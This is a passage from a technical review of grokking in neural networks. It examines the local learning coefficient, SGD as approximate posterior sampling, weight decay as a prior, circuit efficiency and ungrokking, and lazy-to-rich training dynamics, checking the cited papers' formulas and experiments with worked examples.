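Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature of the loss over all the weights, as a proxy for average local curvature. They interpret a fall in either the trace or the LLC as a sign that the network is moving to a flatter region. The two measures can disagree, because curvature depends on how the weights encode a function. For example, a single neuron with output $vw^2$ and a target of 1 has loss $\tfrac12(vw^2-1)^2$. Every setting with $v=1/w^2$ fits perfectly and has an LLC of 1/2, but the trace is $w^4+4/w^2$, which is 5 at $w=1$ and 17 at $w=2$. The true LLC doesn't change under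 such rescaling, which makes it a better measure of volume than the trace. The estimated LLC has only part of this advantage, because the spring makes it sensitive to steepness.

Higher learning rates reduced the severity of grokking, which Cullen and colleagues define as the average gap between training and held-out accuracy over the run. Runs that end below 95% held-out accuracy score zero. Higher rates also lowered the peak of the LLC. The researchers suggest that larger steps steer the network away from sharp regions with a high LLC, but they call this an interpretation, not a derivation. The lower severity is weak support for it, because a network that followed exactly the same path ten times as fast would be on the plateau for a tenth as many epochs and have a much lower severity score. The lower peak is better support, since speed alone would not change the LLC along the path.

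### Whether the formulas explain the fall

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for the LLC of each kind of solution. If lower volume explains why the network leaves the memorising solution, that solution should have the higher LLC. For their main network, with modulus $p=53$ and width $K=1{,}024$, the formulas give these values:

| Solution | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | $p(2p-1)/2$ | 2,782.5 |
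| Memorising, upper bound | $pK/2$ | 27,136 |
| Generalising, all neurons active | $K(3p-1)/2$ | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 343 neurons active | $343(3p-1)/2$ | 27,097 |

At this width, the upper bound is the exact value of the memorising formula. Squared sums of random weights can produce any pattern over the table's 2,809 cells, so 1,024 random neurons give 1,024 independent patterns.

The formula for the generalising solution counts 158 directions for each active neuron. This is the neuron's 106 incoming and 53 outgoing weights, minus one because scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weights down to compensate doesn't change the function. If every neuron is active, the generalising solution's LLC is about three times the memorising solution's, when it should be smaller. It is smaller only if at most 343 neurons, about a third of the network, are active. If the lower bound on the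 memorising solution's LLC is used instead, the limit is 35 neurons.

One of the paper's experiments gives reason to doubt that the active part is so small. At a fixed modulus, the final LLC grew in proportion to network width, although networks of every width generalised. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network isn't the narrow network's solution with redundant neurons added. If the active share stays above about a third as width grows, the formulas put the two solutions in the wrong order at every width. The formula also leaves out neurons whose outgoing weights are zero, although moving those weights away from zero usually changes the output.

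The experiments confirm that the final LLC grows linearly with both the modulus and the width. This is weak evidence for the generalising formula, because $pK/2$ also grows linearly with both.

A more basic problem with the memorising formula is that it freezes the first layer. Its proof in the appendix expands the loss in the second-layer weights alone, so it counts 53 directions per neuron where the generalising formula counts 158. The proof also measures the loss over the whole table and assumes that the frozen-layer solution fits all of it. Such a network would make no held-out errors, so it isn't a memorising solution in the sense that matters for grokking. With 1,024 neurons, a network with a frozen first layer generally couldn't fit even the 1,123 training pairs exactly, because each output would have 1,024 adjustable weights and 1,123 targets.

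A later appendix lets the weights in both layers vary, and its general formula gives half the number of independent directions in which the weights can change the function. But the formula applies only to solutions that are correct on all possible data, so it doesn't give a corresponding value for memorising networks. It also assumes that every change in the function affects the loss. Across all $2{,}809$ addition problems, the network produces only $2{,}809\times53=148{,}877$ numbers, so at most that many independent changes can affect the loss. Half of this is about 74,400, which is less than the 80,896 in the table. The generalising formula therefore can't be right for this task at this width, even by the paper's own method of counting.

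Counting directions on the training set alone wouldn't distinguish the two solutions. The training pairs give $1{,}123\times53=59{,}519$ numbers to fit, and the weights can vary in 161,792 directions. An exact fit with no special structure would probably have 59,519 independent constraints and an LLC of about 29,800, whether or not it generalised. A generalising solution would have a lower LLC only if its structure made many of those constraints redundant. This is plausible for a network built from a few waves, but neither formula calculates the redundancy, so the formulas don't explain the measured fall in the LLC.

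The link between a low LLC and good generalisation has a similar limitation. Watanabe proved that the expected error of predictions averaged over the posterior is about $\lambda/n$ for large $n$. With the memorising solution's $\lambda$ of 27,136 and 1,123 training pairs, this gives an error of about 24. If we treat the squared error as Gaussian noise with variance 1, a network that always outputs zero has an error of only 0.5. The approximation is therefore useless at this sample size, and the training set cannot grow beyond the 2,809 distinct pairs in the addition task.

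### More data and more training

The free-energy expansion, like Rubin and colleagues' equilibrium phases, describes the effect of adding data, while a grokking run adds only training steps. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Chen, Lau and colleagues, examines both kinds of change in one small network.

Their network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. The weights for each input form an arrow in the plane, and in many of the solutions where training lingers, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon leaves out one input and has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The pentagon should therefore hold more of the posterior at small $n$ and the hexagon at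 large $n$. The free-energy formula puts the switch at about 600 examples. When the researchers sampled the posterior with ten data sets at each sample size, the switch came between 600 and 700.

This is good evidence that the expansion can work at moderate sample sizes, at least in a network with 18 weights and biases. But the researchers did not see SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest this move may happen with a low probability per step, and they note that a switch in the posterior need not occur in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier.

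SGD did make other sudden transitions, such as from four corners to five. At each transition, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. Chen and colleagues propose the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which holds that each sudden transition in training corresponds to a transition between the same regions in the posterior as $n$ grows. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two.

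Grokking doesn't fit this pattern. For a transition in training to have such a counterpart, the LLC should normally rise as the loss falls, because more data favor a better fit even when its LLC is higher. In Cullen and colleagues' networks, the LLC fell after they had already fitted their training pairs. The constant terms in the free energy could still produce a counterpart at small $n$, but nobody has calculated them for modular addition. The measured LLC therefore gives little support to the time-as-data claim that training for longer has the same effect as adding examples.

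### SGD noise as a temperature

The other way to connect the LLC with training is to show that SGD's long-run distribution is like a posterior. For this, Cullen and colleagues rely on Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), who analysed SGD with a constant step size as approximate Bayesian inference. With small steps, batch noise makes SGD resemble Langevin dynamics at a temperature set by the learning rate $\eta$ and the batch size $B$.

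In the simplest case, the noise has unit strength in all directions and the batch is a small part of the training set. The temperature is about $\eta/2B$, and the long-run density is proportional to $e^{-2BL/\eta}$, where $L$ is the average loss. The likelihood in the posterior is $e^{-nL}$, so $2B/\eta$ replaces $n$, the number of training examples. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001, as in one of Cullen and colleagues' runs, $2B/\eta$ would be 2.56 million, compared with 1,123 actual training pairs. SGD would concentrate far more tightly on low-loss weights than the ordinary posterior does.

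The effective number of examples, $2B/\eta$, does not depend on the number of steps, so at a constant learning rate it stays the same throughout the plateau. Lowering the learning rate during a run would raise this number, which would be one way for longer training to have an effect similar to that of more data.

Two assumptions in this argument are doubtful for grokking. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, point out that Mandt and colleagues assume quadratic minima, while networks generally have degenerate ones. The argument also assumes that the noise changes little as the weights move. With squared error, the gradient from each training example is proportional to the error on that example, so batch noise nearly disappears once a network has memorised its training set. The noise is therefore weakest during the plateau, when a sampler would need it to find the generalising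 solution.

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relation between SGD and the posterior among the open problems for singular learning theory, and Cullen and colleagues still describe it as open. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) starts from a setting better suited to grokking, because it keeps the training set fixed and studies how training with a small learning rate moves among weights that fit that set exactly. The paper leaves open whether a similar theory covers weights that fit almost exactly, as networks do in practice.

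### A posterior corrected for accessibility

Hennick and De Baerdemacker extend the argument to degenerate minima. They treat the weights late in training as a particle that diffuses through a porous material, where the pores are regions of low loss. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of time. In their model, it grows as

$$R(t) \propto t^{\,d_s/2\lambda},$$

where the *spectral dimension* $d_s$ describes how fast the volume that SGD has visited grows. In a region where the LLC is constant, the long-run density is

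$$p_s(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/D}, \qquad D = \xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s},$$

where $\xi$ is the length scale over which the model averages the motion. If $\rho(w)$ is the prior and there are $m$ training examples, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to $\rho(w)\,p_s(w)^{mD}$. The SGD distribution is then a *tempered* posterior, meaning that the likelihood has a different exponent. They interpret $D$ as a correction for how easily SGD can reach different weights.

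The derivation assumes large batches, a suitably small learning rate, plain SGD, weights near a critical point of the loss, a single number that describes diffusion in all directions, and the existence of a steady state. The most restrictive assumption for grokking is that the LLC is roughly constant within the region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that this tends to hold away from phase transitions, while Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC changes a great deal during grokking. Within a region of constant LLC, $D$ is a single temperature and doesn't make a weight setting more probable for being easier to reach. Ease of reach does matter between regions with different LLCs, but the formula doesn't determine how probability is divided between them, which is needed to compare memorising and generalising solutions.

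To test the result, the researchers trained many identical networks to separate two crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of an approximate posterior obtained by Langevin sampling. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD runs than of the posterior, but after the correction the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero means identical). The match is less impressive because the researchers chose $\xi=0.5$ after checking how well different values fitted the SGD distribution. At this value, $D$ rises with the LLC. The researchers describe $D$ as higher where the LLC is small, which is true only when $\xi$ is above 1.

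They also say that the result explains the agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling that Mingard and colleagues observed. But the main experiments in that work stopped when the network first fit the training data, long before a steady state, so a theory of the long-run distribution can't explain them without a further argument.

The evidence on diffusion supports the claim that the weights move slowly better than it supports a role for the LLC. Hennick and De Baerdemacker predict that $d_s$ is at most $\lambda$ in the long run, and their measurements agree. However, they calculate $d_s$ by multiplying the measured exponent of $R(t)$ by $2\lambda$, so the prediction holds whenever the exponent is at most 1/2, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The agreement therefore confirms only that the weights move no faster than in ordinary diffusion.

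Many of the networks moved much more slowly than that. The measured exponent was 0.33 for a language model with about a million weights and 0.004 for ResNet18, an image classifier. At an exponent of 0.004, training a thousand times as long would move the weights only about 3% further, whereas ordinary diffusion would move them about 32 times as far. A network that moves so little may never get near its long-run distribution in practice, even if that distribution is a tempered posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker leave open how long SGD takes to reach equilibrium and whether it always does.

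## Weight decay as a prior and as a force

During the plateau, the loss gradient and the batch noise almost vanish, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights at the same rate. Weight decay also has the most direct Bayesian interpretation of any part of ordinary training, as a Gaussian prior on the weights. Even if it drives grokking, though, the network may not be moving towards a posterior. It could just be moving towards the minimum of a penalised loss, which is a single point.

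### From a Gaussian prior to a penalty

The penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ in Smith and Le's cost comes from the prior. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $s^2$, minus the logarithm of the prior density is $\lVert w\rVert^2/2s^2$ plus a constant, so $\gamma=1/s^2$. Training usually uses the average loss $L(w)$ over the $n$ training examples instead of the sum. Dividing the cost by $n$ doesn't move its minimum, so the MAP point minimises

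$$L(w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{ns^2}.$$

A gradient step on this sum with learning rate $\eta$ is $w \leftarrow (1-\eta\alpha)\,w - \eta\nabla L(w)$, where the factor $1-\eta\alpha$ is weight decay. Plain gradient descent with weight decay therefore searches for the MAP point.

That search ignores volume, which is why the narrow valley in the earlier example contained the MAP point but less than half the probability. In many dimensions, the MAP point is unlike a typical sample even when there is only one valley. The prior for 1,000 weights is densest at zero, but nearly all draws from it have a norm close to $32s$. When the data don't constrain a direction in weight space, weight decay shrinks the weights to zero along that direction, whereas the posterior keeps the prior's full spread.

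### A network with three weights

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The network computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$ and has to learn to add three numbers from one training example, in which all three inputs are 1 and the answer is 3. Any three weights that sum to 3 fit the training example, but only $(1,1,1)$ computes the sum for all inputs.

Suppose the weights start at $(2,1,-3)$. The gradient is the same for all three, so training adds the same amount to each and reaches a perfect fit at $(3,2,-2)$. For the inputs 2, 5 and 1, the trained network outputs 14 instead of 8. Only a change in the sum of the weights would now raise the loss, so their differences can change without affecting it.

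With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, each step multiplies a weight that gets no gradient from the loss by 0.999, so its size halves in about 693 steps. In this tiny network a decay of 1 would also spoil the fit, so the table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, whose product is also 0.001. The table leaves out a remaining error of less than 1% in the fit.

| Steps after fitting | Weights | Answer for 2, 5 and 1 |
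|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, −2 | 14 |
| 693 | 2, 1.5, −0.5 | 11 |
| 1,386 | 1.5, 1.25, 0.25 | 9.5 |
| 2,079 | 1.25, 1.125, 0.625 | 8.75 |

The network fits its training examples within a few dozen steps and then takes thousands to learn addition. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove that a similar two-phase path occurs for a wide class of losses as the decay $\lambda$ approaches zero. Training first behaves as if there were no decay. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, the weights drift along the set of solutions that training has reached, in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest. The proof does not require noise, and they call the effect purely optimisation-based.

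### A posterior sample that shrinks to a point

If the three-weight network's starting weights come from a Gaussian and there is no decay, training changes only the sum of the weights, and their differences keep their random starting values. Conditioning the same Gaussian on the sum being 3 also fixes the sum and leaves the distribution of the differences unchanged. The trained network is therefore an exact draw from the posterior, and the first-fit claim is true in this case.

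With weak decay, the differences shrink by the same factor in every run. After 693 steps, they are distributed as they would be under a prior half as wide. Throughout the drift, the network is in effect a posterior draw under a Gaussian prior that keeps narrowing. This resembles the time-as-data claim, except that longer training acts like a tighter prior instead of more data. All runs eventually reach the same point. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this point is both the MAP estimate and the posterior mean, but a sampler would never settle there.

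*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs in linear models of any size trained this way, a method called ridge regression. With more features than examples, the data determine the weights in some directions and leave them free in others. The weights converge quickly in the determined directions but shrink slowly in the free ones, by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. The proof covers the early fit, the long period of poor predictions on new data and the eventual good predictions. In the paper's experiments, the delay is proportional to $1/\lambda$, as the theory predicts.

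Their default experiment has 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and a decay of 0.0001. When the model first fits the data, 900 directions still have their random starting values, which gives an expected test error of about 0.9. Decay takes about 23,000 steps to bring this below their threshold of 0.01. Averaging the outputs of about 100 models at first fit would get below the threshold much sooner, because the starting values average out across runs. In this case, a Bayesian who averages over the posterior would therefore predict well from the start, although almost every single draw predicts badly.

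The experiment is an easy test of generalisation because the correct answers are so small that always outputting zero gives a test error of only 0.001. The model passes the threshold mainly because the influence of its starting weights fades. The theorem also covers harder targets, provided there are enough examples.

Xu and colleagues describe grokking in their setting as a transition from a misspecified prior to a well-specified one. This gives a precise form to the earlier suggestion that claims about the network when it first fits the training data and claims about it after long training could refer to different posteriors. But the later "posterior" has no spread left, so any sample from it is the minimum, and calling the final network a sample adds no information.

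### Starting with weights that are too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already proposed a similar account for non-linear networks. They fix the norm of the weights, train only their direction, and plot the resulting losses against the norm. Training loss is high at small norms and then stays near zero, like an L. Test loss has the shape of a U, with its minimum near some norm $w_c$. A network that starts at a larger norm $w_0$ soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. If decay at rate $\gamma$ is then the only force, the network reaches $w_c$ after about

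$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

In a small network trained to imitate another network, doubling the usual starting weights produced grokking when weight decay was weak. Halving the usual weights led to quick generalisation at every decay strength tried. With the doubled weights, the number of steps to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay strength, while the number of steps to fit the training data didn't change.

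Liu and colleagues also produced grokking where people don't normally see it. When they trained a network on only 1,000 MNIST images with enlarged starting weights, its test accuracy rose long after it had fitted the images. On film reviews, a network whose starting weights were six times their usual size fitted its data within 100 steps but began to generalise only around step 1,000. The rise was less sharp than on arithmetic tables. These results are consistent with a prior that starts too wide and then narrows, since the scale of the starting weights is the width of the initial prior.

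Other effects of large weights may contribute to the delay. Adam's steps are about the same size however large the weights are, so turning a long weight vector takes more steps than turning a short one. The researchers also saw delayed generalisation when they trained on molecules without weight decay, and they infer that training has some other regularising effect.

On modular addition, networks grok from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues report that the weight norm grows well above its starting value while the network overfits, then falls below that value as it generalises. The excess must therefore come from memorising. Holding the norm at a small value almost eliminated grokking, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

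### A law for the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that, up to a constant factor, the delay is

$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\lVert w_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert w_{\text{post}}\rVert^2},$$

where $w_{\text{mem}}$ is the network when it has just memorised and $w_{\text{post}}$ is the network after grokking. They trained 293 networks, mostly on modular addition. The delay was close to inversely proportional to the decay ($R^2=0.97$) and to the learning rate ($R^2=0.92$), and its correlation with the logarithm of the norm ratio was 0.91. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few of many input bits, the norm ended higher than it was at memorisation, and none of 15 runs showed a delay.

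There is good evidence that weight decay sets the time scale, but weaker evidence that networks generalise only once their weights reach a particular norm. In ten runs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, the squared norm was about 3,900 at memorisation and about 300 after grokking. Weight decay alone multiplies the squared norm by about 0.998 per step, so it would take about 1,280 steps to reduce it that much. The networks reached 99% accuracy an average of 1,000 steps after memorisation, when decay alone would have reduced the squared norm only to about 530.

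The squared norm shrank at a fitted rate of about 0.0014 per step. Weight decay alone would shrink it at a rate of $2\eta\lambda=0.002$, so it shrank about 30% more slowly than it would have under free decay. One would expect this if the loss gradient were counteracting decay in the weights still in use. Truong and colleagues conclude instead that AdamW speeds up the shrinking, but they compare the fitted rate with $\eta\lambda=0.001$, which is the decay rate for the norm rather than the squared norm.

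Truong and colleagues also claim to prove that a delay requires a higher norm at memorisation than after grokking. Their proof assumes that validation loss stays high whenever the norm is above its final value, which is most of what they set out to prove. Zhang and colleagues' WanD optimiser achieved good generalisation while the weight norm was growing, but it used no weight decay, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

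### AdamW does not search for the MAP point

When Truong and colleagues replaced AdamW with SGD and kept the same settings, the network never fitted its training pairs, and all its weights shrank almost to zero. The researchers attribute this to SGD's inability to separate memorising from shrinking. A simpler explanation is that SGD was correctly minimising the penalised loss. With $\alpha=1$, a network with a squared norm of 300 has a penalty of 150, while a network whose weights are all zero has no penalty and a loss of only $\ln 97\approx4.6$. Under the Gaussian prior that a decay of 1 nominally represents, the zero network has far higher posterior density than the network that groks.

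AdamW can reach the second network because its decay isn't the gradient of a penalty. AdamW divides each weight's loss gradient by $\sqrt{v}$, a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, but not the decay. A weight settles where its average gradient equals $-\lambda\sqrt{v}\,w$, which is the condition for a squared penalty of strength $\lambda\sqrt{v}$. If gradients are typically around 0.0001, a decay of 1 acts like a penalty of strength 0.0001. Since $\sqrt{v}$ differs between weights and changes during training, no fixed Gaussian prior corresponds to AdamW's decay.

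Most of the modular arithmetic experiments use AdamW. Their results can show that a preference for small weights matters, but we can't infer the prior from the weight decay setting.

### Circuit efficiency

The norm of the whole network doesn't explain why learning the rule should require a smaller norm than memorising. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) address this in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* by treating the network as a mixture of a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits (the raw scores for each answer) from a small parameter norm. Larger logits keep reducing the loss even after every training answer is right, but they require a larger norm, which weight decay penalises. Moving norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty.

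Grokking then requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are sufficient with a simulation in which each circuit is a fixed table of answers and training adjusts only its strength. The memorising table needs twice as much norm as the generalising one at equal strength, and its strength grows faster because of the starting values they chose. The simulated network memorised first, and the generalising circuit became noticeable only around step 2,500. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, it never took over. Generalisation was not delayed when both circuits learned at the same speed.

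The optimum of this model is usually a mixture. If making a circuit $w$ times as strong multiplies its norm by $w^{1/\kappa}$, and $P$ is its norm at unit strength, then for $\kappa<2$ the optimal strengths are proportional to

$$P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

The simulation used $\kappa=1.2$, which makes a circuit's strength proportional to $P^{-3}$. If the generalising circuit has norm 1 and the memorising circuit has norm 2, the generalising circuit ends up eight times as strong. For $\kappa\ge2$, the more efficient circuit ends up with all the strength.

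Efficiency should depend on the amount of data. A generalising circuit already gets new examples right, so it needs no extra norm to fit them. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new example, so it needs more norm to keep its logits the same size. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Like the toy posterior for addition, this theory predicts that memorisation wins below a threshold amount of data and the rule wins above it.

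The two thresholds have different causes, because the theory of efficiency doesn't involve the number of tables that fit the data. Since $\alpha=1/(ns^2)$, keeping a penalty on the average loss fixed while $n$ grows tenfold amounts to making the prior variance $s^2$ ten times smaller, whereas in ordinary Bayesian updating the prior stays the same and the data increasingly outweigh it.

Varma and colleagues measured efficiency by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They used random labels to get memorising networks and large training sets to get generalising ones. As the training set grew, memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits, while generalising networks did not. This is good support for the main assumption, but the networks varied widely between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising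 ones.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that a network which has learned the rule will lose it if further training uses too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. They trained networks on the full addition table until they got every answer right, then continued training on only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, although the networks still got all their training pairs right. The fall came abruptly below a certain subset size, which was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. Results were similar on several other modular and permutation tasks.

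Ungrokking counts against an earlier explanation by Shah, one of the paper's authors, that a network keeps a rule it has learned because the gradient is then almost zero. A network that has learned the rule fits any subset of the table, so the gradient should be almost zero for a small subset too. Something other than the fit must favour memorising when data are scarce.

This behaviour could come from sampling a posterior, since a sampler would also return to memorising if enough data were removed. The threshold's independence from decay strength doesn't rule this out. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant rescales the logits but leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged. The width of a Gaussian prior therefore doesn't affect the prior over classifications or, with an all-or-nothing likelihood, the posterior over them. Transformers don't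 have this property exactly, but a posterior could easily give a threshold that hardly depends on the width of the prior.

Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and reach middling accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call *semi-grokking*. They trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly semi-grokked, and one example reached 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before they generalised fully. With 1,532 pairs, one network rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect it had found a more efficient generalising circuit.

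These runs are close to the equilibrium test proposed earlier, which starts some networks from a memorising solution and others from a generalising one. Networks that started from the rule reached about 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 pairs, while a network that started from random weights reached it with roughly 2,000. Between these dataset sizes, the outcome depends on the starting point even after millions of epochs. Varma and colleagues also found that networks started from the rule always ended with lower training loss than those started from random weights. The randomly started networks had therefore either stopped at a worse minimum or not finished training, so the two groups had not reached a common long-run distribution.

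Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplification. They have since acknowledged that their attempts to make quantitative predictions mostly failed. They had expected real circuits to follow the power law between strength and norm that their simulation assumes, but nearly all their evidence went against it. The qualitative predictions are still impressive, because nobody had reported ungrokking before the theory predicted it. Varma and colleagues consider the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since some networks grok without weight decay.

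### Error and complexity in other models

Grokking can occur without circuits or neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced it in linear regression with two training points and four features, three of them irrelevant. Their loss is the squared error divided by the noise variance, plus each weight's squared distance from its prior mean divided by the prior variance, so minimizing it is a standard search for the MAP point. The model fitted its training data early, but validation accuracy caught up only around epoch 2,000. Grokking did not occur without weight decay, and a clear delay required initial weights of 0.9 on the irrelevant features and 0.0005 on the relevant one.

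Miller and colleagues also found grokking in Gaussian processes used for classification. Training adjusts the settings of the covariance function, such as how quickly two inputs become unrelated as they get further apart. It maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the total probability of the training labels. That logarithm is minus the free energy, so this objective takes volume into account, unlike the MAP objective. The bound has one term that rewards fit and another that penalises distance from the prior. When they removed the penalty, grokking disappeared.

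They suggest that grokking may be possible whenever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. Their Gaussian processes show that this can happen even when the search descends an explicitly Bayesian quantity. The settings of these processes still follow the gradient to an optimum, so the search isn't sampling, even though its Bayesian objective accounts for volume.

Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay by adding 10 to 40 random bits to each example in six small arithmetic tasks. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. More irrelevant bits give a network more ways to fit the training set by accident. Both a count of memorising functions and a theory of slow learning would predict a longer delay, so this result doesn't help to choose between them.

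### Simplicity that the norm misses

In *Deep Grokking* (2024), networks of the same depth trained on different amounts of data generalised quite differently, although their norms fell along nearly the same smooth curve. This is a problem for the idea that one range of norms favours generalisation, because networks with the same norm should then generalise about equally well. The result fits circuit efficiency better, because the same total norm can be divided differently between memorising and generalising circuits, and Varma and colleagues found that this division shifted towards the generalising circuit as data increased.

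In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measure a network's complexity by its compressed size instead of its weight norm. They round the weights and simplify the weight matrices as far as a set tolerance on the training loss allows, then compress the result with a standard file compressor. The compressed size rose while networks memorised modular arithmetic and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised. DeMoss and colleagues argue that a small norm isn't a sufficient explanation of grokking, because it is only one way for a network to be simple.

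Compressed size is more closely related than the norm to volume in weight space, which is what matters for a posterior. If a large region of weight space has nearly the same loss, a rough description is enough to specify a point in it, so a short description suggests a large volume. The evidence for using compressed size instead of the norm is limited, though. All the regularised networks used weight decay, so the experiments don't show complexity falling independently of the norm. The result also depends on the compression method. When the researchers only rounded the weights, complexity no longer rose and then fell for addition and subtraction in networks whose only regulariser was weight decay.

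*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) shows that penalties favouring weights with many zeros, low-rank matrices, or task-specific structure can also lead a network from memorising to generalising. In Bayesian terms, each penalty corresponds to a different prior at the MAP point. The squared norm therefore has no special role, and any penalty that favours the generalising solution over the memorising one may have the same effect.

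Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values corresponds to a Laplace prior. The MAP point under this prior often has many weights at exactly zero, but a posterior draw has zero probability of containing even one, because the prior has a continuous density. If a network generalises because the penalty has made it sparse, it resembles the MAP point rather than a posterior draw.

### A minimum that a posterior may share

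The weight-decay experiments are strong evidence that a preference among perfect fits helps determine where training ends, but little evidence that networks reach each fit as often as a posterior would require. Varma and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, so their networks had no batch noise to sample with. The starting weights and training pairs determined each run, apart from rounding errors. In the linear case, where the mathematics is fully worked out, weight decay removes exactly the randomness that had made the first fit a posterior sample.

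Minimising the penalised loss and sampling from the posterior still give the same answers on every pair if the addition table has both the lowest penalised loss and nearly all the posterior mass. Ordinary grokking experiments use enough data to strongly favour the addition table on both counts, so their results can't be used to distinguish minimisation from sampling.

Semi-grokking is more informative because neither circuit dominates. In the toy posterior for addition, a draw near the critical dataset size is either the correct table or one that does little better than chance on held-out pairs. A minimum of the penalised loss can combine both circuits in one network, which would explain accuracies such as 83%. Semi-grokking therefore slightly favours the minimum over the posterior as an account of training, but a realistic prior might also give substantial probability to tables that are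 partly right.

A more direct test would use Langevin dynamics to train at several temperatures with the same data and Gaussian prior. A temperature near zero would favour the MAP point, and a temperature of 1 would give the full posterior in the long run. If the critical dataset size for ungrokking stayed the same across this range, the distinction between the MAP point and the posterior would hardly matter for modular addition. If it changed, volume would be affecting whether the network memorises or learns the rule in a way that the penalised loss doesn't capture, and one could see which temperature best matches ordinary training.

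## Explanations that rest on the dynamics alone

Several accounts of grokking use neither a prior nor a posterior. They attribute the delay to training dynamics in which fast weight changes fit the training data and slow ones make the network generalise. Such an account could be true without contradicting the sampling claim, so we have to check what each experiment changed.

A posterior depends on the data, the prior and the likelihood, but not on the learning rate, the optimiser or the precision of the arithmetic. If changing one of those last three alters which functions networks finally reach, the long-run claim is false for at least one of the settings compared. If the change affects only when networks generalise, the long-run claim survives, but the first-fit claim may not. With a shorter delay, a network may already generalise when it first fits its training data, whereas with a longer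 delay it would have memorised the data at that point.

### A lazy phase and a rich phase

While the weights $w$ stay close to their starting values $w_0$, a network is approximately linear in its weights:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

In the linear approximation around the initial weights $w_0$, the gradients $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ act as fixed features of the input $x$, and training only changes how the network combines them. Training is *lazy* while this approximation holds and *rich* once the features change. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily, with features poorly suited to the task, and later learns better ones.

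They control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. At $\alpha=100$, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far as at $\alpha=1$ to change the output by the same amount, so the features hardly change. With squared error, a larger $\alpha$ also speeds up the early change in the output by a factor of $\alpha^2$, so they divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. Enlarging the starting weights has almost the same effect as raising $\alpha$, which could explain why Liu and colleagues were able to produce grokking by starting with large weights.

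In their main experiment, a two-layer network learns the function $y=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$, which depends on a single direction $\beta$ in the $D$-dimensional input. The features of a random network represent linear functions well and quadratic ones badly. A lazy network therefore needs on the order of $D^2$ examples (roughly 10,000 for $D=100$), while a network that learns features needs on the order of $D$ (roughly 100). Kumar and colleagues expected grokking between these limits. Their network failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalised without a marked delay with 500. During grokking, the network first moves towards a linear fit to the data, which raises the test loss because the target has no linear part. The neurons then turn towards $\beta$, and the test loss falls.

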